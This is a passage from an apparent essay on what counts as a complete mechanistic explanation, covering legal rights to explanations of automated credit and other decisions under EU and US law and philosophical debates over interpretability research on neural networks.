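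Lee and Ross contrast this with the view of the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accepts that physics could in principle explain any single event that a higher-level science explains. Sober thinks the strongest possible objection to the physical account is that it "explains too much". Lee and Ross better describe how biologists choose their explanations, but their criterion is harder to apply to a neural network, where researchers can change every number directly. The possibility of control therefore does little to favour one level of description, and researchers must rely mostly on prediction and generalisation to choose between levels. The criterion also provides no method for dividing up an unfamiliar system.

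### Explanations in the world and explanations for someone

What counts as a complete explanation also depends on what kind of thing an explanation is. Craver defends an ontic view, taken over from Salmon, on which the explanation of an event is the part of the world's causal structure that brought the event about or sustains it. If a burst blood vessel has paralysed a patient's arm, the burst vessel explains the paralysis whether or not a doctor ever finds it. Bechtel defends an epistemic view, on which explanations are representations that people make to understand something. On this view, the explanation is the doctor's description of the burst vessel, not the vessel itself.

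On Craver's view, the explanation is the mechanism itself, so only a description of it can be incomplete. A description is incomplete whenever it omits a relevant factor, even if every reader is satisfied. For Bechtel, completeness depends partly on what users want to understand and can follow, so an accurate wiring diagram that omits nothing might still explain nothing if it is too large for anyone to follow.

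The dispute is partly verbal, because people use "explanation" in both senses, as Craver acknowledges. The contrasts of 2020 also bring the two views closer together. A person has to choose +50 mV as the alternative to +35 mV, because nothing in the world singles it out, but the facts then determine which factors are relevant.

Each view still helps prevent an error that the other allows. People who care only about understanding may accept a clear and satisfying account that is false, as Watson's account of the holes in RNA was, while those who care only about the causal structure may offer a complete record that its recipient can't use. An explanation of an AI decision has to avoid both errors if it is meant for the person the decision affects.

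### Five requirements

Together, these debates yield five requirements for a complete mechanistic explanation. Philosophers have disputed every one.

1. *The phenomenon and the contrast are stated precisely.* In 2007 Craver asked for more than this, namely an account of every feature of a phenomenon. Lee and Ross object that the product of a metabolic pathway has a production rate, a boiling point, a density and many other features, and that different facts explain each of them. They would ask only why a fruit fly's eyes are red rather than white, or red rather than black, and treat these as separate questions. Craver and Kaplan's use of contrasts comes close to the same position.

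2. *The account includes all the relevant factors and no others.* Sober sees no explanatory fault in adding lower-level details. Batterman and Rice object from the other side, because they think a model can explain while representing almost none of the factors at work in the real system. Chirimuuta likewise denies that every good explanation has to describe the mechanism.

3. *The account shows how the parts are organised, without gaps.* Grains of sand can change places without altering the weight of the pile, but the wheels of a clock can't change places without stopping it. Lee and Ross reply that some good causal explanations skip the intermediate machinery. A map of a metabolic pathway, for example, shows which substances turn into which others, much as a road map shows routes, and it can omit what drives each step. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, accepts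 the requirement but points out that philosophers had not specified how anyone could demonstrate that an account meets it. He proposes using simulations of mathematical models to test whether the known factors are sufficient. If a simulation fails to reproduce the behaviour, something is missing or wrong. Success is weaker evidence, since Hodgkin and Huxley reproduced the nerve impulse before anyone had identified the channels.

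4. *The account correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the parts.* This requirement comes from Woodward, who also held that it must be possible to change one part without disrupting how the others work. The definition of a mechanism that most philosophers now accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leaves out this further condition. Peter Machamer and James Bogen reject the emphasis on interventions altogether, because they think that causation consists in what parts actually do and not in what would have happened otherwise. But they decline to say what productive activities have in common. Franklin-Hall therefore objects that they can't explain why a membrane's idle vibration should not count as one.

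5. *The parts are real components.* Stuart Glennan once proposed that it should be possible in principle to take a part out of its mechanism and study it elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be too strict for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. Franklin-Hall's objection that mechanists lack a general test for good parts affects the other requirements too, because nobody can list the relevant factors or intervene on the parts without first deciding what the parts are.

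## Legal rights to an explanation of automated decisions, 2016 to 2026

The judges in the asbestos cases could only work with what medicine knew about the cause of a cancer. A company that uses a computer to refuse a loan is better placed to explain the decision, because it runs the system that made it or can question the supplier. In 2016 the European Union (EU) adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which obliges such companies to give people some information about automated decisions, though lawyers disagreed for years about how much.

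### The wording of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

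Neither article mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Only Recital 71 does, listing a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the regulation but aren't legally binding.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the regulation would in effect create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that someone could check, for example, whether a model was less likely to recommend loans for minority applicants. This minimum does not require explaining the mechanism that connects the inputs to the predictions.

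Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text mentions it only in the recital. They also argued that a company could satisfy Article 15 by describing how its system works in general, which it could do before deciding anything about the person. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that year that information is "meaningful" only if it enables people to use their rights under the regulation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had the stronger argument about drafting history. But Selbst and Powles gave the more sensible reading of Article 15, because people can do little to contest a decision if they don't know the grounds for it.

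On either reading, the word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who denies a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 applies only if the employee rubber-stamps the recommendation.

### Explaining a refusal without opening the black box

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way around the dispute. They saw four obstacles to a right to look inside the system: the GDPR did not contain one, it would have covered few decisions anyway, complex systems are hard to explain meaningfully to the people affected, and companies want to protect trade secrets. But people mostly want an explanation to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result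 next time, and Wachter and colleagues argued that none of these aims requires knowing the system's internal logic.

Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the input would have changed the decision. In their example, an applicant learns that a lender refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have granted it at £45,000. More formally, the system returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those values had been different and all other variables had stayed the same. Ideally the change should be as small as possible. They wanted companies to give these explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human took part.

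A lender that would make their example true is easy to construct. Suppose Lender A scores applicants as follows, with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 60:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000 scores 2 × 30 − 3 × 10 = 30, so Lender A refuses. With an income of £45,000 the score would have been 2 × 45 − 3 × 10 = 60, which is just enough.

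But an applicant without debts would also have scored 2 × 30 − 3 × 0 = 60. Clearing the debt is the smaller change in pounds, at £10,000 compared with a £15,000 rise in income, but the larger change in proportion, because the debt has to fall by 100% and the income has to rise by only 50%. Wachter and colleagues left the choice of measure open and advised companies to give several counterfactuals, taking into account which facts a person can change.

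Suppose Lender B ignores debt and lends to everyone who earns at least £45,000. The sentence about income is just as true of Lender B. If the applicant gets a rise to £45,000 but also borrows £5,000 for a car, Lender B will approve the loan, while Lender A will refuse it again, because the score is 2 × 45 − 3 × 15 = 45. Lender A's explanation was still correct, since it assumed that everything else stayed the same, but it didn't include how much debt mattered.

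More counterfactuals would help here, because the statement about clearing the debts is false of Lender B. With enough of them, the applicant could work out the whole rule but not how the system carries it out, just as counterfactuals could not distinguish the two small networks that compute "exclusive or".

These statements are causal explanations by Woodward's standard, because they describe what would have happened if the input had been different. They also specify a contrast, refusal rather than approval, as Craver and Kaplan recommend. An applicant who only wants the loan has little reason to ask for more, but the limitation matters more to someone who suspects that the lender reached its decision unlawfully.

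### Factors instead of signals

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) approached the question by examining when American law already requires people to explain their decisions. They found little consistency. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must give reasons, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. A manufacturer may be liable for a badly designed product whatever its reasons for the design.

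They found more consistency in the content. An explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar cases end differently, or two different cases end the same way?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued that a legal explanation of an AI system's decision does not require knowing "the flow of bits" through the system, any more than explaining a person's decision requires knowing the signals between their neurons. If the question is whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can change only the applicant's race and run the system again. A different result would be a sufficient explanation in law, and the company would not have to reveal anything about the system's internal workings.

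They also suggested checking an explanation by testing whether it predicts the system's decision, both in the case at hand and in slightly different cases. Suppose Lender A says it refuses everyone who earns less than £45,000. This fits the original applicant, but someone with an income of £40,000 and debts of £5,000 scores 2 × 40 − 3 × 5 = 65 and gets the loan. A regulator who tried enough variations would find that the explanation was wrong.

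Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that, for now, AI systems should meet a standard similar to the one for humans. Under a weaker standard, companies could use AI to avoid duties that their employees would have had. A stricter standard could burden small firms and push companies towards systems that are easy to explain but less accurate. Their proposal is already stricter than the human standard in one respect, because no court can test a loan officer on a thousand variations of one application. Philosophers have since debated whether it is fair to demand more of AI than of people.

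The proposal works best when the investigator knows which factor to vary. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledged, a system can easily reconstruct a person's age or gender from shopping data without receiving it as an input. The investigator may then have no gender entry to change, and would need shopping data that differed only in what it revealed about gender. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended that companies collect the protected information and use it only for testing. This is a reasonable answer for known categories such as race and gender, but it helps little with a factor that nobody has thought of.

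### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lenders gave reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an application to give the applicant the specific reasons or tell them that they can request those reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the principal reasons and rules out some evasive ones, such as saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

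The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender that uses a scoring system can select the reasons. One method is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, and to name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. Suppose that the people who just pass at Lender A have, on average, an income of £42,000 and debts of £8,000. The comparison is then:

| Factor | Points for those who just pass | Points for the applicant | Shortfall |
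|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84 | 60 | 24 |
| Debt | −24 | −30 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The notice would give income as the main reason and debt as the other, but it would not have to state how much higher the income should have been. According to the commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The order of the reasons can also mislead someone who wants to know what to change. Debt accounts for only 6 of the 30 missing points, but paying it off would have gained this applicant all 30.

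In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, stated that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying that its algorithm is too complicated to understand. The lender must therefore know which factors its system used, but it need not know how the system combined them.

### Reasons that justify a decision

A true statement of the factors behind a decision may still fail to give people what the law usually expects of reasons. Wachter and colleagues mention a person who trusts someone more for being a Capricorn. A lender with that prejudice could truthfully tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had been born a month earlier. This is a valid counterfactual explanation, but it does not justify the refusal.

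*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues, in discussing credit scoring, that the usual methods for generating explanations are inadequate for law. It calls instead for "justifiable AI", an idea connected with presenting the legal rationale and evidence for a decision. On this view, the law should interpret "explanation" broadly enough to include a justification.

The objection is strong where the law requires a decision-maker to have good grounds. A judge's written reasons allow the defendant to find an error and appeal, and the appeal court assesses them as legal reasons, not as a report of what happened in the judge's brain. Even a complete list of the facts that influenced the judge's sentence would not be enough.

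A counterfactual explanation can help an applicant contest a decision when the fault is obvious, as when the Capricorn explanation exposed an absurd ground. But if the explanation cites the applicant's postcode, the applicant still can't tell whether the postcode predicts repayment or whether the lender may lawfully use it.

The same objection applies to mechanistic explanations. A complete account of how a network's neurons turned the postcode into a refusal could help establish the grounds for the refusal, but it would not show that the refusal was fair or lawful, so someone would still have to defend those grounds.

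### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The dispute over the GDPR reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved, and the agency challenged the order in court, claiming that it had a trade secret to protect.

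The agency had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court held that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The agency disclosed nothing further, and the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. CK sued again. By then, clear signs had emerged that the agency's information was wrong, since it showed that she had very good credit, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

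An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that the agency should disclose at least four things:

1. the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
2. the mathematical formula behind the score
3. the value it had given CK for each factor
4. the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

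The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation as to the functioning of the mechanism" behind an automated decision, and of its result. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that the information is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court used Recital 71 to interpret the binding article. Its ruling settled that the right exists for decisions within Article 22.

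The explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The Court held that a complex mathematical formula alone is not concise and intelligible enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. A company that sent someone the full trace of a neural network's computation would therefore not have met its duty. The complexity of its system does not excuse it from that duty.

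The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept something much simpler, such as telling CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The Court was only making a suggestion about profiling of this kind, but the suggestion makes it hard to read "mechanism" as referring to a system's internal parts.

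The words "actually applied" are more demanding, because an explanation that fits the result is not enough if the agency used a different procedure. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how its "actual" profiling had produced a result so unlike the one it had given CK. In Craver's terms, the agency owed her a how-actually account, but only of the procedure and principles.

Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The authority or court may therefore receive the formula even if the applicant gets only a short explanation. The Court also held that Austria could not keep a law that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

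### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people another right to an explanation (Prighter, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

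Article 86 applies to the systems listed in Annex III of the act, except those for critical infrastructure. The other areas include education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026). The article can cover decisions made with a computer's help as well as those a computer makes alone, so it can apply when a bank employee follows a system's recommendation. However, it requires a description of the system's role, which takes less detail than a description of how the system works. An employer might have to say that software ranked the applicants and that a manager interviewed the top ten, and give the main grounds for rejecting a particular applicant.

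The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. On 27 July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems in Annex III, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. The amendments do not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

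Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A company could argue that, until that rule applies, it has no high-risk system to explain. A person seeking an explanation could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too. The second argument fits the amendment's text better, though the first is not unreasonable.

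The GDPR may change as well. Kowalski reported in August 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend it.

### Whether any of these rules requires a mechanism

None of these rules requires a mechanistic explanation in the philosophers' sense. American lenders have to name the principal factors, and organisations covered by Article 86 have to describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Court of Justice came closest when it recognised a right to an explanation of "the mechanism", but it was willing to accept an account of how different data would have changed the result.

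Mechanisms could still be relevant as evidence because the Court requires accuracy. Lender A's score is simple enough for its staff to know which principles it applies, but a company using a neural network may have only an explanation that matches the outputs it has tested. If the network reconstructs gender from shopping data, for example, an explanation that mentions only spending habits omits something that a later applicant in CK's position would want to contest. Tests on the inputs might reveal this if someone thinks of the right ones, and examining the network's interior might reveal it even if nobody does. Article 58 of the GDPR already lets supervisory authorities obtain from a company all the information they need for their tasks. That could include a network's weights, but the authority would still have to work out what the network was doing with them.

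## Philosophers on whether neural networks need mechanistic explanation, 2019 to 2026

Since about 2019, philosophers of science have debated whether people should want mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which the law does not demand. Some hold that neural networks are already as explainable as anything else in science. Others think an adequate explanation must describe a network's inner organisation, while sceptics doubt that people need one when a system works well.

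### The argument that networks are already explainable

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) denied that complexity makes a neural network less explainable. Many computer scientists believe that accuracy trades off against explainability, because hard problems need complex networks, which are hard to explain. If people also need an explanation before they can trust a system, the most accurate systems deserve the least trust. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher found this conclusion odd, since accuracy should count in a system's favour.

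Erasmus and colleagues start from four accounts of explanation: Hempel's deductive and statistical models, Salmon's causal processes, and the new mechanists' entities and activities. Each account specifies how an explanation must connect to what it explains, but none limits the explanation's length. If an outcome can be deduced from a law and some observations, it can still be deduced when the law is replaced with a hundred more detailed laws that together entail it. Likewise, a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. They conclude that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable, which they call the indefeasibility thesis.

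They then apply all four accounts to a network that classifies mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in a hospital it agreed with radiologists 90% of the time.

- *Deductive:* The weights, the architecture and the numbers that encode an image, together with the rule that the network chooses the most probable class, entail how it classifies that image.
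- *Statistical:* The training procedure and the training data make it probable that the network's classifications are accurate.
- *Causal processes:* The image enters the first layer, and signals pass from neuron to neuron until the last layer produces a classification.
- *Mechanistic:* Neurons and layers are the entities, and signalling is their activity. The account can stop there because people who study networks treat the workings of the chip as unproblematic.

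So the network has explanations, but people lack understanding, according to Erasmus and colleagues. Understanding requires both an explanation and a person who can grasp it, and an engineer may grasp one that a radiologist or a patient cannot. Complexity can therefore prevent understanding without preventing explanation. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way is to cover fewer cases. If a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, an explanation restricted to positive numbers can simply be that the output equals the input.

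### Prasetya, Páez and the missing discovery

Yunus Prasetya replied in 2022 that the survey had left out an influential account of explanation in which complexity does matter. According to Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, scientists explain by deriving as many phenomena as they can from as few patterns of argument as they can, as Newton did when he derived the fall of an apple and the orbit of the moon from the same laws. A derivation that needs millions of weights found in only one network unifies very little, so Prasetya concluded that complex networks are not explainable in Kitcher's sense. Erasmus and Brunet admitted the omission but answered that networks can have unifying explanations and that interpretation methods help provide them.

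Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, rejects the whole strategy ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). Páez considers the claim that networks are explainable "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because every output has one. It is false if it means that people can always give a true description of what produced the output. Páez also thinks that Erasmus and colleagues misapply each of the four accounts:

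- Hempel required laws to be general, but a list of weights describes one artefact built for one purpose.
- To say that a reliable classifier was probably right is to repeat that it is reliable, which tells nobody how it reached a particular classification.
- The "signals" that pass between neurons are numbers and not physical quantities, so talk of causes and mechanisms is only an analogy. The chip does work physically, but Páez sees no way to match its physical events with the mathematical operations.

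Páez is right about Hempel's laws, and right that the statistical version explains the network's overall accuracy instead of a single classification. The objection about causes is weaker. If changing a neuron's activation changes the output, the neuron counts as a cause on Woodward's test, whichever chip the network runs on. Páez agrees that a theory like Woodward's would have suited networks better. Erasmus and colleagues had declined to use it because Woodward wants explanations to be deeper or more satisfying than the older models require, and they did not want such preferences to decide whether something is explainable.

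Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings of the weights would make equally good predictions. Such settings do exist, and the two small networks that compute "exclusive or" are an example. But anyone who has the file containing the weights can read them directly. Páez's argument therefore applies only to people who can see just the inputs and outputs, such as outsiders whom a company refuses to show the file.

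Páez would drop the word "explanation" and aim for understanding, which people demonstrate by using a system successfully. Someone who understands a network can say what it would have done with a different input, and can repair it, improve it or game it. A simplified model of the network can make this possible without being strictly true. This proposal has the advantage of making understanding testable. However, a false model can guide its users well for a long time and then fail when the inputs change.

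Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, raise a simpler difficulty for Erasmus and colleagues. Computer scientists who want to make a network interpretable are usually trying to understand the network itself, not an explanation they already have but find hard to follow. This fits Millière and Buckner's view that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless as an explanation of what it does in a given context. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that such a description is an explanation nobody understands, and that calling it useless only restates their own view.

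That reply understates what is missing. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant premises make an explanation worse without disqualifying it. By Craver and Kaplan's standard, an explanation of why the mammogram network answered "dense" rather than "fatty" should include only what made the difference, and the full list of weights includes far more. Someone still has to find out which parts of the network made the difference, and would learn something new about the network by doing so. The indefeasibility thesis can therefore be true of the four accounts even if most of the work of explaining the network's answer remains to be done.

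### Why Kästner and Crook want to explain the whole system

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that most research on explainable AI cannot explain how a network works as a whole. They call its approach "divide and conquer", because researchers develop many separate methods, each for a particular audience and purpose. These methods include counterfactual explanations and the popular LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single input to show which properties of that input counted most. Kästner and Crook accept that such methods work well for their purposes, but argue that the separate results don't show how the network's parts work together, and so give little help in predicting what it will do in a new situation.

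Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from the internet. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. No one had expected this from ordinary reliability tests, and a method that highlights the label as important would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the network's interior found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans airport luggage for weapons.

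They conclude that safety requires knowledge of a system's functional organisation, meaning which parts matter, what each does and how they work together. They also cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, one of the postponed rules, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations. The CLIP example supports a slightly weaker conclusion. A tester who thought of sticking labels on fruit would have found the weakness without examining the network's internals. But no tester can try every possible image, and knowing what the neurons do helps by suggesting which tests to try.

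### Taking a network apart and rebuilding it

Kästner and Crook recommend the strategies that biologists use. Rabiza (2024) sets these out in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* as decomposition, localisation and recomposition. The first two come from Bechtel and Richardson. In recomposition, researchers build a model from the parts they think they have found, to check whether those parts produce the behaviour.

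Both works use the same case, a study of the image-recognition network InceptionV1 by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. The study concerned a circuit, which is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. This circuit detects curves, and it involves about 50,000 of the network's parameters. The work went roughly as follows:

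1. For each neuron in the first five layers, the researchers generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They then sorted the neurons into families, such as those that respond to lines, to curves or to contrasts of colour.
2. They followed the connections backwards from the curve neurons to the input. Simple filters for edges feed neurons that detect rough lines, these feed neurons for lines and early curves, and those in turn feed the curve neurons.
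3. They considered a rival hypothesis, that the neurons respond only to certain curved objects. They therefore showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the neurons still responded.
4. They took an empty network, set its weights by hand to follow the scheme they had worked out, and found that its curve detectors responded very much like the trained ones.

Kästner and Crook regard the last step as a severe test, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably have failed it. The study is also a counterexample to Páez's claim that nobody can understand how an opaque network's weights relate to the features of its input. The researchers understood this relation for this circuit and could describe the algorithm in a few sentences.

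Rabiza's other case is a small language model studied at Anthropic. Its individual neurons often responded to several unrelated things, so the researchers looked for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents in one neuron or across many. They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge, who did not know which were features and which were neurons, found the features much easier to interpret, and activating a feature changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways. Nobody rebuilt this layer by hand, as researchers had done with the curve detectors, so this case is weaker evidence that the parts they found are the ones the network really uses.

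Rabiza concedes that a strict mechanist might not accept either account, because Craver asked for a description without gaps, and a description of a network in terms of neurons and features omits the physical machine that runs it. Rabiza therefore calls such accounts mechanism sketches, but defends the omission. The same computation can run on many kinds of hardware, so its parts can be defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. This is also a good answer to Páez's complaint that a network has no genuine mechanism. Rabiza may even concede too much. If the network would have given the same answer on any working chip, Craver and Kaplan's standard excludes the chip from the explanation. The hardware matters when it affects the result, for example when a self-driving car's processor is too slow.

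### How far such an account could reach

Kästner and Crook respond to the objection that large networks are hopelessly complex by arguing that researchers look for patterns, each of which may involve many parameters and recur throughout a network, and that useful explanations need not cover every parameter. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion. They respond to the objection that neuroscientists still don't understand the brain by pointing out that researchers can run any experiment they like on a network and can design networks that are easier to study. They add that findings may carry over from one network to another, since networks that perform the same difficult task efficiently may come to work in similar ways.

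These are good reasons to try, but the curve detectors belong to the early layers of one network, and Kästner and Crook had asked for an account of the whole system. They decline to set a general standard for how much mechanistic understanding is enough, because different purposes require different amounts. An airport would still have to work out how many of its scanner's circuits someone must explain before it could judge whether the scanner was safe. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that the research is expensive and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

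### What researchers now mean by "mechanistic"

Research of this kind is called mechanistic interpretability, a term that Olah introduced in 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe 2024) reports that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from the then-popular maps that highlight the most important pixels in an image. It found that people had come to use the term in four ways: for research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, for any research on a network's interior, for the work of the community that grew up around Olah's project, and for interpretability research in general.

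Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, under which an explanation must trace a complete causal path from a network's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe show how demanding this is using induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated pattern. Given the text ABABA, these heads find an earlier A and the B that followed it, which helps the model predict that B comes next. This mechanism is causal, but it is only one stage of the path. A complete account would also need to explain how the model detects that two items are repeating and how it gets from the earlier B to its prediction. The strict definition excludes most early work in the field, and few researchers had adopted it by 2024.

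*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, proposes four conditions instead:

- *Model-level.* The explanation is about the network itself, and not about the larger software system that supplies it with tools or prompts.
- *Ontic.* The explanation refers only to things that really exist. "The pen fell because the aether pushed it" describes a cause, but there is no aether.
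- *Causal-mechanistic.* The explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions something real but gives no steps.
- *Falsifiable.* Evidence could show that the explanation is wrong.

An explanation can meet these conditions without being a good one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a full trace proves that a network gives a certain output for a certain input, but they consider traces poor explanations because they are neither concise nor illuminating. They also require a faithful explanation to match what the network computes at each stage, not only its output. The two "exclusive or" networks differ in these intermediate computations.

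Restricting explanations to models can leave a decision unexplained, because people mostly deal with systems in which a model calls other programs, produces several answers and chooses among them, or works alongside other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that an account of the model may be insufficient for such systems. If a lender's system looks up an applicant in a faulty database, for instance, even a perfect account of the language model would miss the fault.

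Another disagreement is about whether each network has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think so, although they allow that the best version to give someone depends on what that person knows and wants to do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* rejects the assumption that there is a single true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists, for example, describe a nerve cell at several levels, none of which is the only real one. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. A decomposition that is good for controlling outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. This seems the safer position, since nobody has shown that a large network has just one correct set of parts. It still rules out decompositions that wrongly predict the effects of interventions at their own level of description.

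### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made the most direct challenge to requiring mechanistic explanations. He argued that medicine relies on careful tests of whether a treatment works, and that medical AI should meet the same standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and scientists are still unsure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London also argued that patients would be worse off if hospitals insisted on explainable systems that were less accurate.

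The history of medicine also shows that a plausible mechanism can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppress irregular heartbeats that often precede sudden death. In a trial reported in 1989, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

Kästner and Crook reply that nobody can test a network exhaustively, because it has too many possible inputs and may fail unpredictably on new ones. A drug trial can't cover every patient either, but people's bodies are fairly similar, whereas a network's new inputs may have nothing in common with those in the test. The strength of this reply depends on the system. The mammogram network receives one kind of image and has been compared with radiologists in a working hospital, so London's standard suits it well. The standard suits a general-purpose system much less well, because users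 may ask such a system for almost anything. Kästner and Crook allow that in some cases a system's functional organisation may not matter.

### The charge of a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued, also in 2019, that people demand more transparency from machines than from one another. People accept explanations of human decisions in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons, even though the decision-maker may be unaware of a bias and make up reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues thought similar explanations should be enough for machines.

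One reply draws on Millière and Buckner, who point out that tests designed for people rely on assumptions about how people work. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether someone can recognise another person's false belief. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories without changing the reasoning they required, and performance fell sharply. Psychologists know a good deal about how this ability develops in children, so a child who passes the test has very probably understood the story, but a network may have passed because its training data contained similar stories.

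The same reasoning applies to stated reasons. When a loan officer says that an applicant's debts were too high, listeners can rely on what they know about how people weigh debts. They have no such knowledge of a network, so treating the two differently isn't necessarily unfair. Researchers can also examine a network's interior in ways nobody could examine a judge's brain, and it is reasonable to ask for more where more is available. But Ullman exposed the weakness by asking better questions, without looking inside the network. The reply therefore justifies stricter tests for machines more clearly than it justifies a demand for mechanistic explanations.

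### Whether other methods would do

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is a poorly defined goal and that people want it only as a means to other ends. According to Beisbart and Räz, these ends include justifying a system's results, detecting discrimination and combining a system's judgment with a person's. Krishnan thought that each can be described without mentioning interpretability, and that people should therefore pursue them directly. To detect discrimination, for instance, an auditor could compare how often a lender's system refuses equally creditworthy applicants from different groups.

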